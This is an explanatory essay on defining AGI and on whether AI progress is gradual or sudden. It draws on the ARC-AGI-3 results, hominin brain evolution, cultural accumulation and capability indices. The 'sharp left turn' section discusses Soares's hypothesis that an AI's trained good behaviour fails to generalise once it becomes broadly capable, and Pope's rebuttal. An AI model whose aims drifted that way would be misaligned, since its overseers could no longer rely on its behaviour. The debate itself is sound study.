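*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies several definitions of AGI to the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on levels of ability or psychological tests, and under that of the AI researcher François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. The claim could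 not be judged under economic definitions without data on how much human labour AI replaces. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions and did the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the comparison is an illustration rather than an independent test, as the paper acknowledges.

The paper connects the dispute to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. People argue endlessly over what counts as art, for example, partly because calling something art also praises it. Calling a system AGI also makes it sound important, and can affect a company's value or lead governments to act. Aguilera Briones therefore expects the argument to continue however capable AI becomes, and asks who gets to set the definition and what they gain from it.

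Forecasts depend heavily on how AGI is defined. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. This 69-year gap is hard to explain, because jobs consist of tasks. Rewording a question can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. But Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training who use the same definition and data still disagree widely, so agreeing on a definition would remove only some of the disagreement.

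In another essay, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with a nuclear explosion, which was a milestone because everyone could see that it had happened and it changed the military situation at once. They argue that no level of AI ability would have sudden effects on the world, and that effects on the economy would depend on how fast people adopt the technology. Governments and businesses therefore couldn't work out what to do from a company's announcement that it had built AGI. This argument is convincing about the economy, where adoption takes time, but less so about abilities that a single user could turn into serious harm, since those don't need wide adoption to matter.

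### What to call GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 people disagreed about whether a test result showed that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra was AGI. The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions. A player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and humans can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model.

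OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), described the test as saturated, meaning too easy to measure further progress. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026) attributed the higher score to the software around the model. Marcus disputed that Astra is AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026). The dispute was about what the scores meant rather than whether they were correct.

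Hendrycks and colleagues count success at such games as reasoning about new problems, which is worth 10 of the 100 points in their definition. GPT-5 already had 7 of those 10, so full marks would have raised its total only from 57 to 60. Astra may well have improved in other areas too, but this test does not measure them. The result counts for more under Chollet's definition, because the games test how well a system learns something unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues thought earlier models were already AGI, so in their view Astra could not be the first.

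People also disagree about what counts as part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues might consider software that makes up for a poor memory another contortion. But a person who solves a problem with a notebook still gets the credit. Majumdar's approach avoids this disagreement by treating Astra with each harness as a separate case, so both scores are equally correct.

The 37-percentage-point gap is more useful for judging safety than the AGI label is. The same model did far better with different software around it, so a tester who used only the standard harness would have greatly underestimated its abilities. Likewise, a safety test of a model in one setup may not cover the same model in another, whether or not it is called AGI.

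## What the evolution of human intelligence shows

People who disagree about whether a clear line separates narrow AI from AGI often appeal to human evolution, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. They use it because it is the only process known to have produced general intelligence.

Those who expect a threshold point out that human intelligence required little evolutionary change. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated 6 or 7 million years ago, while animals have had brains for over 500 million years. Yet there are now about 8 billion humans and perhaps 170,000 to 300,000 wild chimpanzees, whose survival depends on human decisions. Yudkowsky has long argued that a modest improvement to an unimpressive AI system could likewise produce an enormously more powerful one.

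Those who deny a threshold point out that every child was about as intelligent as its parents. Seven million years of human evolution is some 280,000 generations of 25 years, and none of them was the first intelligent one. They see no reason to expect a threshold in AI if human evolution had none.

Both sides have their facts right. But the argument from generations makes the sorites mistake, because a change can be very large even if it has no exact starting point. The argument from chimpanzees shows that humans became far more powerful than other apes, but not that individual brains suddenly got much better or that AI developers would see a similar jump.

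### How quickly brains grew

Hominins are humans and the extinct species on our side of the split from chimpanzees. Their skulls show roughly how large their brains were. The averages below come from Tattersall (2023), *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, and the dates are approximate. Chimpanzees average 405 ml.

| Species | Lived (years ago) | Average brain volume | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
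| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million | 360–370 ml | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3 million | 446 ml | 4 |
| *Homo ergaster* | 1.9 to 1.5 million | 825 ml | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* in Java and China | 1.6 million to 110,000 | 959 ml | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 200,000 | 1,227 ml | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 400,000 to 40,000 | 1,415 ml | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | 300,000 to 12,000 | 1,499 ml | 29 |
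| *Homo sapiens*, today | | 1,330 ml | over 500 |

Hominin brains grew by about 900 ml over the last 3 million years, an average of less than a hundredth of a millilitre per generation. Researchers disagree about how steady the growth was. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 285 skulls covering about 7 million years. It separately estimated growth within a species over time and differences between older and newer species, which earlier studies had mixed up. It also took body size into account and repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data to allow for uncertain dates, body weights and family trees.

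The researchers found that brains grew relative to body size within species, and that this explained the whole long-term increase. Growth was faster in later species, such as Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*, than in early ones. These findings contradict an older view that brains grew in brief bursts separated by long periods without change. Because 184 of the skulls came without a body weight, the researchers had to draw one for each from the range for its species. But the result changed little when they filled these gaps differently, or when they left out every species with only one skull.

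In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) found a less steady pattern in brain volume unadjusted for body size. Among 233 specimens, volume hardly changed from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million years ago, levelled off until 700,000 years ago, and rose again until about 10,000 years ago. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* (2013) describes an 80% jump in brain size around 1.9 million years ago, when temporary lakes covered much of the East African rift.

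Such jumps look sudden only on a graph that covers millions of years. An 80% increase spread over the half a million years of Gingerich's first period of growth would be about 0.003% per generation. Gingerich also estimates that brain size typically shifted by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, about as much as biologists measure for traits in living populations. Most of these shifts cancelled out, and the long-term trend was over a thousand times slower. So the fossils provide no evidence that brain size ever jumped within a few generations.

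Brain size is also a poor measure of ability. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived on an Indonesian island until some 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 ml, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024). Human brains today are about 11% smaller than the Ice Age average in the table. Tattersall therefore thinks that modern thought departed from the trend towards larger brains rather than resulting from it.

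### A scaled-up primate brain

Counting neurons gives a better comparison than volume. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues dissolved brains into a liquid with the cell nuclei spread evenly through it, then counted the nuclei in small samples. In four human brains they found an average of 86 billion neurons, compared with an estimated 28 billion in a chimpanzee.

In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain has about as many neurons as one should expect in a 1.5 kg primate brain. Among primates, the number of neurons grows roughly in proportion to the brain's mass. Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, so a 1.5 kg rodent brain would have only about 12 billion. Humans are unusual because they have the largest primate brain.

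Species with more neurons are not always more intelligent either. An African elephant has 257 billion neurons, nearly all in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Only 5.6 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the part most involved in reasoning, compared with 16 billion in humans. This difference in the cortex seems to explain why elephants are less intelligent than humans, but another team, using a different counting method, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its cortex.

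Both sides of the AI debate can use the finding about primates. It suggests that evolution did not need a radically new kind of brain to produce human intelligence, which fits a continuum between narrow AI and AGI. But if tripling an ape's brain was enough to produce us, a similar increase in the size of an AI could also have large effects. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that if larger systems were so much better, developers would already be using huge amounts of hardware before they reached AGI. A sudden gain would then be likely only if something had prevented them from scaling up earlier.

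The counts don't measure how neurons connect, and some small genetic changes can have a large effect on the brain. A gene called ARHGAP11B, which humans have and chimpanzees lack, makes the cortex grow larger when researchers add it to developing ferrets or marmosets. This effect comes from a change to a single letter of DNA. Neanderthals also had the gene, so it cannot explain what happened later in our own species.

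### Whether animals think differently in kind

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli disagreed in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They accepted that animals notice visible relations, such as which of two branches is thicker, but argued that only humans reason about relations that don't depend on appearance, such as how a key is to a lock as a password is to an account. In their view, this one difference explains why only humans have language, understand other minds and reason about hidden causes.

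Researchers test a simple form of this ability by showing an animal two identical shapes, then having it choose between another identical pair and a pair of different shapes. None of the new shapes looks like the first ones. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows passed such a test. They had trained the birds to match single features, such as colour, but not relations. This is evidence against a strict divide, but perhaps weak evidence, because the crows might have responded to how varied each picture looked. Penn and colleagues had already proposed this simpler explanation for other results of this kind.

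Humans have a much clearer advantage in learning from each other. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tests about space, quantities and causes, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On tests of social skills, such as copying a solution or following a pointing hand, the children got about 74% right and the apes 33% to 36%. The experimenter was human, which may have helped the children, but their advantage over the chimpanzees still seems to be mainly in learning from other people.

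Chimpanzees can learn skills from others that they would not have invented themselves. In a 2024 experiment at a sanctuary in Zambia, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees a box that released a nut if an animal fetched a wooden ball, held open a drawer and put the ball in. None of the chimpanzees worked it out in three months. The researchers then trained one animal in each of two groups, and 14 others learned from those two. Chimpanzees still seem to lack the long accumulation of such skills, each adding to the last.

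### Whether language came from one mutation

Language is the most popular candidate for a real jump. In *Why Only Us* (2016), Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick trace language to a mental operation called Merge, which joins two items into a unit and can then join that unit to something else. "Read" and "books" make "read books", which can become part of "want to read books", and so on without limit. Merge seems to have no halfway version, since a mind either can apply it to its own results or can't. Berwick and Chomsky therefore suggest that a small rewiring of the brain, possibly from a single mutation, made language possible all at once.

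*Evolutionary dynamics do not motivate a single-mutant theory of human language* (de Boer and colleagues, 2020) tests this with the mathematics of how mutations spread. Most new mutations, even useful ones, disappear by chance within a few generations. If carriers of a mutation have a fraction s more surviving children than other people, and s is small, the chance that it spreads to everyone is about 2s. That is 2% for an advantage of 1%, and nearly 20% for an advantage of 10%. Mutations with huge benefits are therefore more likely to spread if they occur, but in the model their rarity more than cancels this out. The most probable history in the model has a moderate number of mutations with moderate benefits.

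A single mutation is still possible, because improbable events do happen. But evolutionary theory gives no reason to expect one, so anyone who believes there was one needs evidence from linguistics or genetics. Püschel told Big Think that a mixture of genes, environment and behaviour probably shaped the growth of the brain as well.

Other recent work makes language look less isolated. In 2025 Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported that wild bonobos combine their calls, and that in some combinations one call changes the meaning of the other, roughly as an adjective does. Nobody has shown that bonobos can combine calls into longer and longer sentences. Also in 2025, Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues used genetics to estimate a minimum age for the human capacity for language. All human populations have language, so the capacity is probably at least as old as the earliest split between them, which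 the researchers put at about 135,000 years ago. The estimate leaves open how long the capacity took to develop.

Tattersall thinks that people whose brains could already support language invented it spontaneously. If so, human abilities changed suddenly, with no sudden change in human biology at the time.

### What stone tools show

*No Country for Oldowan Men* (2019) dates the oldest stone tools to 2.6 million years ago, close to when the first *Homo* species probably appeared, and notes that this led some researchers to wonder whether making them required a larger brain. Since 2015, archaeologists have known of tools about 3.3 million years old, made well before brains grew much. Tattersall credits the invention of stone tools to one or more species of australopith, hominins with brains only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's, and notes that their brains did not grow afterward.

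The early tools may not have needed culture either. In 2022 William Snyder and colleagues gave 25 people who knew nothing about toolmaking some stones and a puzzle that required something sharp. Each person worked alone, but between them they reinvented the basic early techniques. Cumulative culture builds on earlier inventions until the result is beyond what anyone could invent alone. To find out when it began, Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make stone tools from the last 3.3 million years. Tools that apes or untrained people can make take up to about six steps. Hominin tools stayed within that range until 1.8 million years ago, then took four to seven steps until 600,000 years ago. After that the number rose quickly, to as many as 18.

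This fits fairly well with Gingerich's second period of brain growth, which began around 700,000 years ago. But skills involving wood, food or social customs leave few traces, so hominins may have accumulated them earlier.

Some archaeologists have argued for a much later leap. Richard Klein proposed that a genetic change about 50,000 years ago reorganised the brain and led to the art, ornaments and complex tools that people left in Europe soon afterwards. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks rejected this in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000). They showed that the supposed signs of a revolution, including blades, bone tools, fishing, pigments and long-distance trade, had appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier. These skills emerged at different times and places, some more than 250,000 years ago. The change looked sudden in Europe because people arrived there with skills they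 had developed elsewhere. In 2023 Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will reviewed the newer evidence from Africa and again found no revolution. They found no steady progress either, because skills came and went in different regions.

The biggest change in human power came later still. About 12,000 years ago there were a few million people, all hunter-gatherers. Over the next 480 or so generations, about 0.2% of the time since the split from chimpanzees, the population grew to 8 billion and people built nuclear weapons, without any growth in brain size.

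### How gradual change can have sudden effects

A group keeps a skill only if the next generation copies it correctly. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) gives an example based on work by the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland. If each generation copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts 1/(1−p) generations on average. Raising p from 90% to 95% therefore doubles the skill's average lifespan from 10 generations to 20, and raising it to 99% extends the lifespan to 100.

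So far the curve is steep but has no threshold. One appears if existing skills help people invent new ones. Suppose each generation of a group invents one skill independently, plus one more for every 20 skills the group already has. The stock of skills settles where inventions balance losses, at 1/(1−p−0.05), where p is the share of skills retained each generation. That gives 20 skills when p is 90% and 100 when p is 94%. Above 95%, inventions always exceed losses and the stock grows without limit. At 96%, it eventually grows by 1% per generation, doubling about every 1,700 years.

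A parent who copies skills with 94.9% accuracy and a child who copies them with 95.1% accuracy would seem identical to anyone who met them. Populations made up of people like each of them would also have similar numbers of skills for the first few thousand years. But if both populations started with no skills, after 100,000 years the one like the child would have more than 50,000 skills and the one like the parent fewer than 1,000. Both of the original arguments can therefore be partly right. No generation was the first intelligent one, but humans may still have crossed a threshold in how knowledge builds up across a population, rather than in any individual mind.

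The real curve was probably smoother than the model's, with a less sharp threshold. Some skills are much easier to copy than others, so a group could start to accumulate simple ones long before it could keep difficult ones. The model also leaves out population size, though a larger group can keep a skill that most of its members fail to learn. These complications might explain why skills in Africa came and went for so long.

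### What natural selection favoured

What human evolution implies about AI depends on why apes lack advanced culture. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that natural selection hardly favoured it. A chimpanzee's life does not depend on designing technology or doing science, so selection had little effect on those abilities for most of evolutionary history. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge, even when the group gains a lot. Once conditions changed, simple improvements that selection had never favoured may have been available, and progress was fast.

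AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems all along, so Christiano expects usefulness to grow fairly continuously. AI Impacts further concludes from this kind of argument that someone who had bred animals for human-like success could have produced a creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was like a human but somewhat less capable. A system a little below human level would then be only a little less useful than a human, and far more useful than a chimpanzee would be at office work.

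Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew at different rates in different species, and they take this as a sign that selection for larger brains varied in strength. Their findings fit part of this account but do not show that selection began to favour culture at any particular time.

Ngo agrees that the argument is plausible but finds it far from fully convincing. He considers three possible reasons why other species lack advanced cultural skills and gives rough odds that each is the most important:

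- Culture may not be very useful to a species until its general and social abilities are close to ours (40%).
- Culture may be useful to the species while natural selection does not directly favour it (45%).
- Cultural skills may be too complex to evolve until the other abilities are in place (15%).

Only the 45% option supports Christiano. The other two suggest that a mind may gain a lot once it has the right prerequisites, even if someone is trying to improve it the whole time. Ngo also doubts that the obstacle to selection was so great, because chimpanzees and other animals have evolved other behaviours that help the group at some cost to the individual.

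He thinks AI researchers could probably also overlook something simple and powerful for a long time, and he puts only a 30% chance on humans continually pursuing all such improvements. For example, many researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* described the limits of simple ones. Developers may also train AI on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that more useful skills follow, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3 to predict text. They would then be selecting for something other than usefulness, much as evolution did.

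One reply to Ngo is that Christiano's argument only requires researchers to keep the models that turn out to be useful, even if finding them took no cleverness. Companies have strong reasons to keep such models. The history of chatbots also supports Christiano. Models far below human level in many respects have attracted millions of paying users, so AI has not gone through a long stage of being almost useless followed by sudden success. This does not rule out a later jump in some ability that current models lack.

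The two sides are closer than they seem. Ngo says that working through the argument moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast transition, and that the gradual transition Christiano predicts is still much faster than most people expect. Christiano gives a fast transition about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### The sharp left turn

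In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares used human evolution to make a more specific prediction, which he called the "sharp left turn". He expects an AI to eventually learn to reason well enough to become capable in many fields at once, including ones far from its training. He does not expect its good behaviour to carry over to those fields, because training produced that behaviour only in familiar situations. His main analogy is that natural selection shaped humans to spread their genes, but they invented contraception once they became capable enough.

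In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope rejects an argument that compares AI training to human evolution. The argument is that evolution built human brains, which learn far faster than evolution does, and human abilities then quickly grew beyond anything evolution had put into the genes. On this view, AI training would likewise produce something inside the AI that improves much faster than the training itself.

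Pope replies that humans progressed so suddenly because of a bottleneck that AI does not share. A person may learn for decades, but almost none of that knowledge passes into the genes, so for most of our history nearly everything an individual learned was lost when they died. Once culture became good enough to carry knowledge to the next generation, an enormous amount of learning that would previously have been lost began to accumulate. AI training has no comparable loss to eliminate, because it stores what the model learns directly in the model, and developers train each new model on the knowledge that humans have already accumulated.

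Pope also rejects the analogy with contraception. Developers test whether an AI's behaviour carries over by training a model and then using that same model somewhere new. Modern people, however, grew up in the modern world, so their brains learned from different experiences than their ancestors' did, and different training naturally leads to different desires. Pope accepts that AI progress could speed up sharply, for example if AIs contribute to AI research or look for their own training data. He denies only that human evolution is evidence that alignment would fail at the same time.

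Pope's explanation of the human case is convincing and fits the evidence from tools and from children. His claim that AI has no similar bottleneck seems less convincing, since the models Hendrycks and colleagues tested could not store lasting memories. A developer who gave models lasting memory and let many copies share what they learned would remove a barrier somewhat like the one culture removed for humans. The gain might still be smaller than for humans, because the models already start with so much human knowledge.

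The researcher Steven Byrnes argued in a 2025 review of this debate that humans went from stone tools to spacecraft without anyone giving them new training data, because they could discover things, judge which discoveries were sound and build on them. An AI able to do the same would keep creating new situations that its developers could not have trained it for. Byrnes uses evolution only to show that such open-ended learning is possible. A separate argument is still needed to show that the AI's aims would go wrong along the way.

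### Whether humans are a precedent

The argument that AGI has no precedent leaves out humans because it applies only to non-biological intelligence. But human evolution proves that general intelligence can arise from ordinary matter through a process without foresight. It also proves that one species can gain power over all the others, and that the others can be unable to stop it. We can't tell from either fact how often this happens or how it would go with machines.

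Humans are also the only known case of evolution producing intelligence at the level that matters for AGI. Tattersall notes that brains grew independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*, which suggests that the growth was more than a fluke. But those lineages were close relatives with similar bodies, so they are less independent as trials than three unrelated animals would be. Crows, parrots and octopuses became clever separately, but none of them developed science.

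The only observers of evolution's success in producing general intelligence are the beings it produced. Members of a technological species would look back on a history that led to them whether such species arose on half of all suitable planets or on one in a billion. Our own existence is therefore weak evidence about how easily general intelligence emerges, though philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect. The effect is less serious for details such as whether brains grew before tools became complex, since we could have existed with either order.

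Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will suddenly jump in power near the human level. She thinks the human record, with its slow brain growth and late explosion of culture, had a 90% chance of looking as it does if minds in general have such a threshold, and a 60% chance if they don't, because a change in natural selection or the start of culture could have produced the same record. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises her estimate from 30% to about 39%. Someone who found Christiano's and Pope's explanations completely convincing would use a ratio near 1 and barely change their estimate. These numbers are only illustrations, but a very large ratio is difficult to justify when both sides have good explanations of the human record.

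Differences between humans and AI limit the comparison further. Developers can inspect an AI, test it and change its goals, at least while it is weak, which no other species could do to early humans. But computers can copy software almost perfectly in seconds, while human culture spread through slow and unreliable copying between people. The hundreds of thousands of years between the first complex tools and the first cities are therefore a poor guide to how long a similar change would take in machines.

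The human case is most informative about where to look for a threshold. A scientist comparing a human brain from 100,000 years ago with one from today would find nothing to suggest that only one of the two people lived in a world with nuclear weapons. The difference came from what large numbers of people had learned and passed on. Tests of a single AI model could similarly miss an ability that appears only when many copies work together and keep what they learn.

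## Whether machine abilities have grown gradually or in jumps

People disagree about whether machine abilities have grown steadily or in jumps, even though the record is far more complete than the hominin fossil record. Testers can measure an AI model within days of its release, while fossil studies have roughly one hominin skull for every thousand generations. A discontinuity is a jump in a measured quantity far larger than expected from its earlier trend, so the answer depends on which quantity people choose and how they extend the trend.

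### Combining many tests into one index

A single test rarely stays useful long enough to show a trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explained in 2025 that models soon get nearly every answer right, and that scores on the harder replacement test can't be compared with the old ones.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines test scores into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to its *Epoch impact report 2025*, the index draws on more than three dozen tests and uses at least four scores for each model. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point has meaning only relative to those two models.

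Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability. The chance that a model of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ−b))), where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. As a(θ−b) rises from −3 to 3, the chance goes from 5% to 95%, and half of that gain comes between −1 and 1. So even if ability grows at a constant rate, the chance of answering any one question correctly will start low, rise quickly and then level off.

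GPT-4 scored 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in March 2023, and GPT-4.5 scored 138 two years later. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. The line it fits to the reasoning models is also nearly 5 points above the line for the other models at the date of the switch, a one-off gain equal to about nine months' progress at the old rate.

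To check this, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, two separate straight lines did best, though several accelerating curves did almost as well. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line was enough. WeirdML gives a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have trained their models intensively. The speed-up may therefore cover a narrower range of abilities than a "general" index suggests.

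The latest scores are above the faster line too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. Epoch's line predicted about 168 for that time, but the upper end of its 90% prediction interval was about 174, so this one score could be due to chance.

### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

METR, a research organisation in California, measures how long people take to do a range of software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models and fits a curve to each model's success rate against task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. The horizons below are the rounded figures in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

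| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | 12 hours |

The gain from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 is three times as large as all the progress before it when measured in hours, but it is only two of the about seven and a half doublings since GPT-4. The ECI rose by just 5 points over the same six months. Hours and doublings are both valid scales, but progress looks explosive on a chart in hours and close to a straight line on a chart in doublings.

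Time horizons have also begun to double faster. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that they grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a large share of the computing budget and companies could no longer expand that training so quickly.

METR's tasks became too short for the leading models before anyone could check that prediction. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) stated that most of the tasks took people eight hours or less and that the leading models could already do many of them. METR added longer tasks in January 2026, but Opus 4.6, released the next month, solved some of the hardest, so few tasks were left that could show its limit. METR's interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is more than a year of progress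 even at tenfold a year. In May 2026 METR listed Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful in AI research were getting harder to measure.

Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that we can learn almost nothing about AI's effects on the world from the measure. METR's tasks have answers that a computer can score, involve no other people or AI agents, and seldom carry a penalty for mistakes. Witkin also objects that the times come from a very small and biased sample of people. These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon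 as the ability to do any 12-hour job. They matter less for whether there have been jumps, because METR gave different models the same kind of task, and a consistent bias would affect the level more than the trend.

### Scores that rose from almost nothing

Individual tests show the steepest rises. On ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, the ARC Prize Foundation reported a best score of 0.5% when it released the test in March 2026. With the foundation's own software, Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 63% in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9%, but with different software, so including that score would make the final rise look more than twice as large as it was.

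The model that scored 0.5% was Opus 4.6. Epoch gives it an ECI of 155, Opus 5 an ECI of 162 and Astra 167. Across these three models, the first score rose from 0.5% to 63%, while ECI rose 12 points, roughly what the ECI trend predicts for ten months.

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). But Epoch had replaced the problem set in between. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes a version with 43 problems, which followed a review that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

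The corrections explain little of the rise. Suppose errors had made it impossible to get credit for 42% of the original Tier 4 problems. A model that scored 5% on the full set would then have scored about 9% on the sound problems, far below 97.6%. The errors would have affected a strong model's score much more, because no model could have scored above 58% on the old set, and progress would have appeared to stall.

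Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

### Emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about sudden gains before, under the name "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) used the term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Versions of GPT-3 with up to about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, scored close to zero on arithmetic such as three-digit addition, while the 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of similar cases and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from small models.

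Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring method. In one large collection of tests, over 92% of the supposed jumps appeared under one of two measures that give no credit for nearly right answers. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

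Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right and has the same independent chance of success at each step.

| Accuracy per step | Success on all ten steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 3.1 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 69 |

An improvement from 80% to 99% on single steps would look moderate, but it would take a model from nearly useless to reliable at finishing whole tasks. The last column works like METR's time horizon. Each time the error rate halves, the model can handle tasks about twice as long, so if errors fall at a constant percentage rate, the horizon grows exponentially. The example leaves out the ability to notice and correct mistakes, which would also lengthen the horizon.

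Sometimes a measure that gives no partial credit matters more than a smoother one. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong place, even if every other digit is right. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a finer measure can reveal progress before a useful ability appears, but the ability can still appear quickly.

Later work found that changing the scoring method does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when scoring gave partial credit. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied a tiny network learning a kind of addition. The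 network memorised its training examples, and its test score jumped only much later, but it had been gradually learning the general rule well before the jump. The researchers could track this only because they had worked out how the network did the sums, which nobody can do for most abilities of a large model.

thezvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI recently published how its models' perplexity, a version of the same text-prediction measure, has improved over time, and proposed using it to pace development. Improving models would not easily reach the limit of this test. But if Du and colleagues are right, a new ability could appear while perplexity keeps falling smoothly, with no visible sign in the curve.

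### How often other technologies have jumped

AI Impacts has looked for jumps throughout the history of technology to see how surprising one would be in AI. It measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. In computer chess, for example, it found a jump in 2007 worth a little over five years.

Grace (2020) reported that AI Impacts' study of discontinuous progress had examined 37 trends by April 2020. It found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once on some measure, and five more that brought between ten and a hundred years. The study's main page, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), counts 53 events that were smaller or less certain. The early examples that Discover mentions include the high-temperature superconductors found from 1986 and the first nuclear weapons, which brought about 6,000 years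 of progress at once.

A technology's chance of such a jump is probably much lower than ten in 37, and AI Impacts calls it "extremely low". Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers deliberately looked for technologies that seemed to have jumped, and that they had no formal procedure for choosing them.

Whether progress looks like a jump here also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive energy per unit of weight. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in energy per unit of cost, though it had little evidence. The improvement by weight still mattered, because it meant a single bomber could destroy a city.

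By this standard, nothing in the ECI comes close to a large discontinuity. The switch to reasoning models equalled about nine months of progress, and Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead of the faster trend. ARC-AGI-3 had almost no earlier trend to compare with, and AI Impacts excludes measures that go from zero to something, because every new measure does that once.

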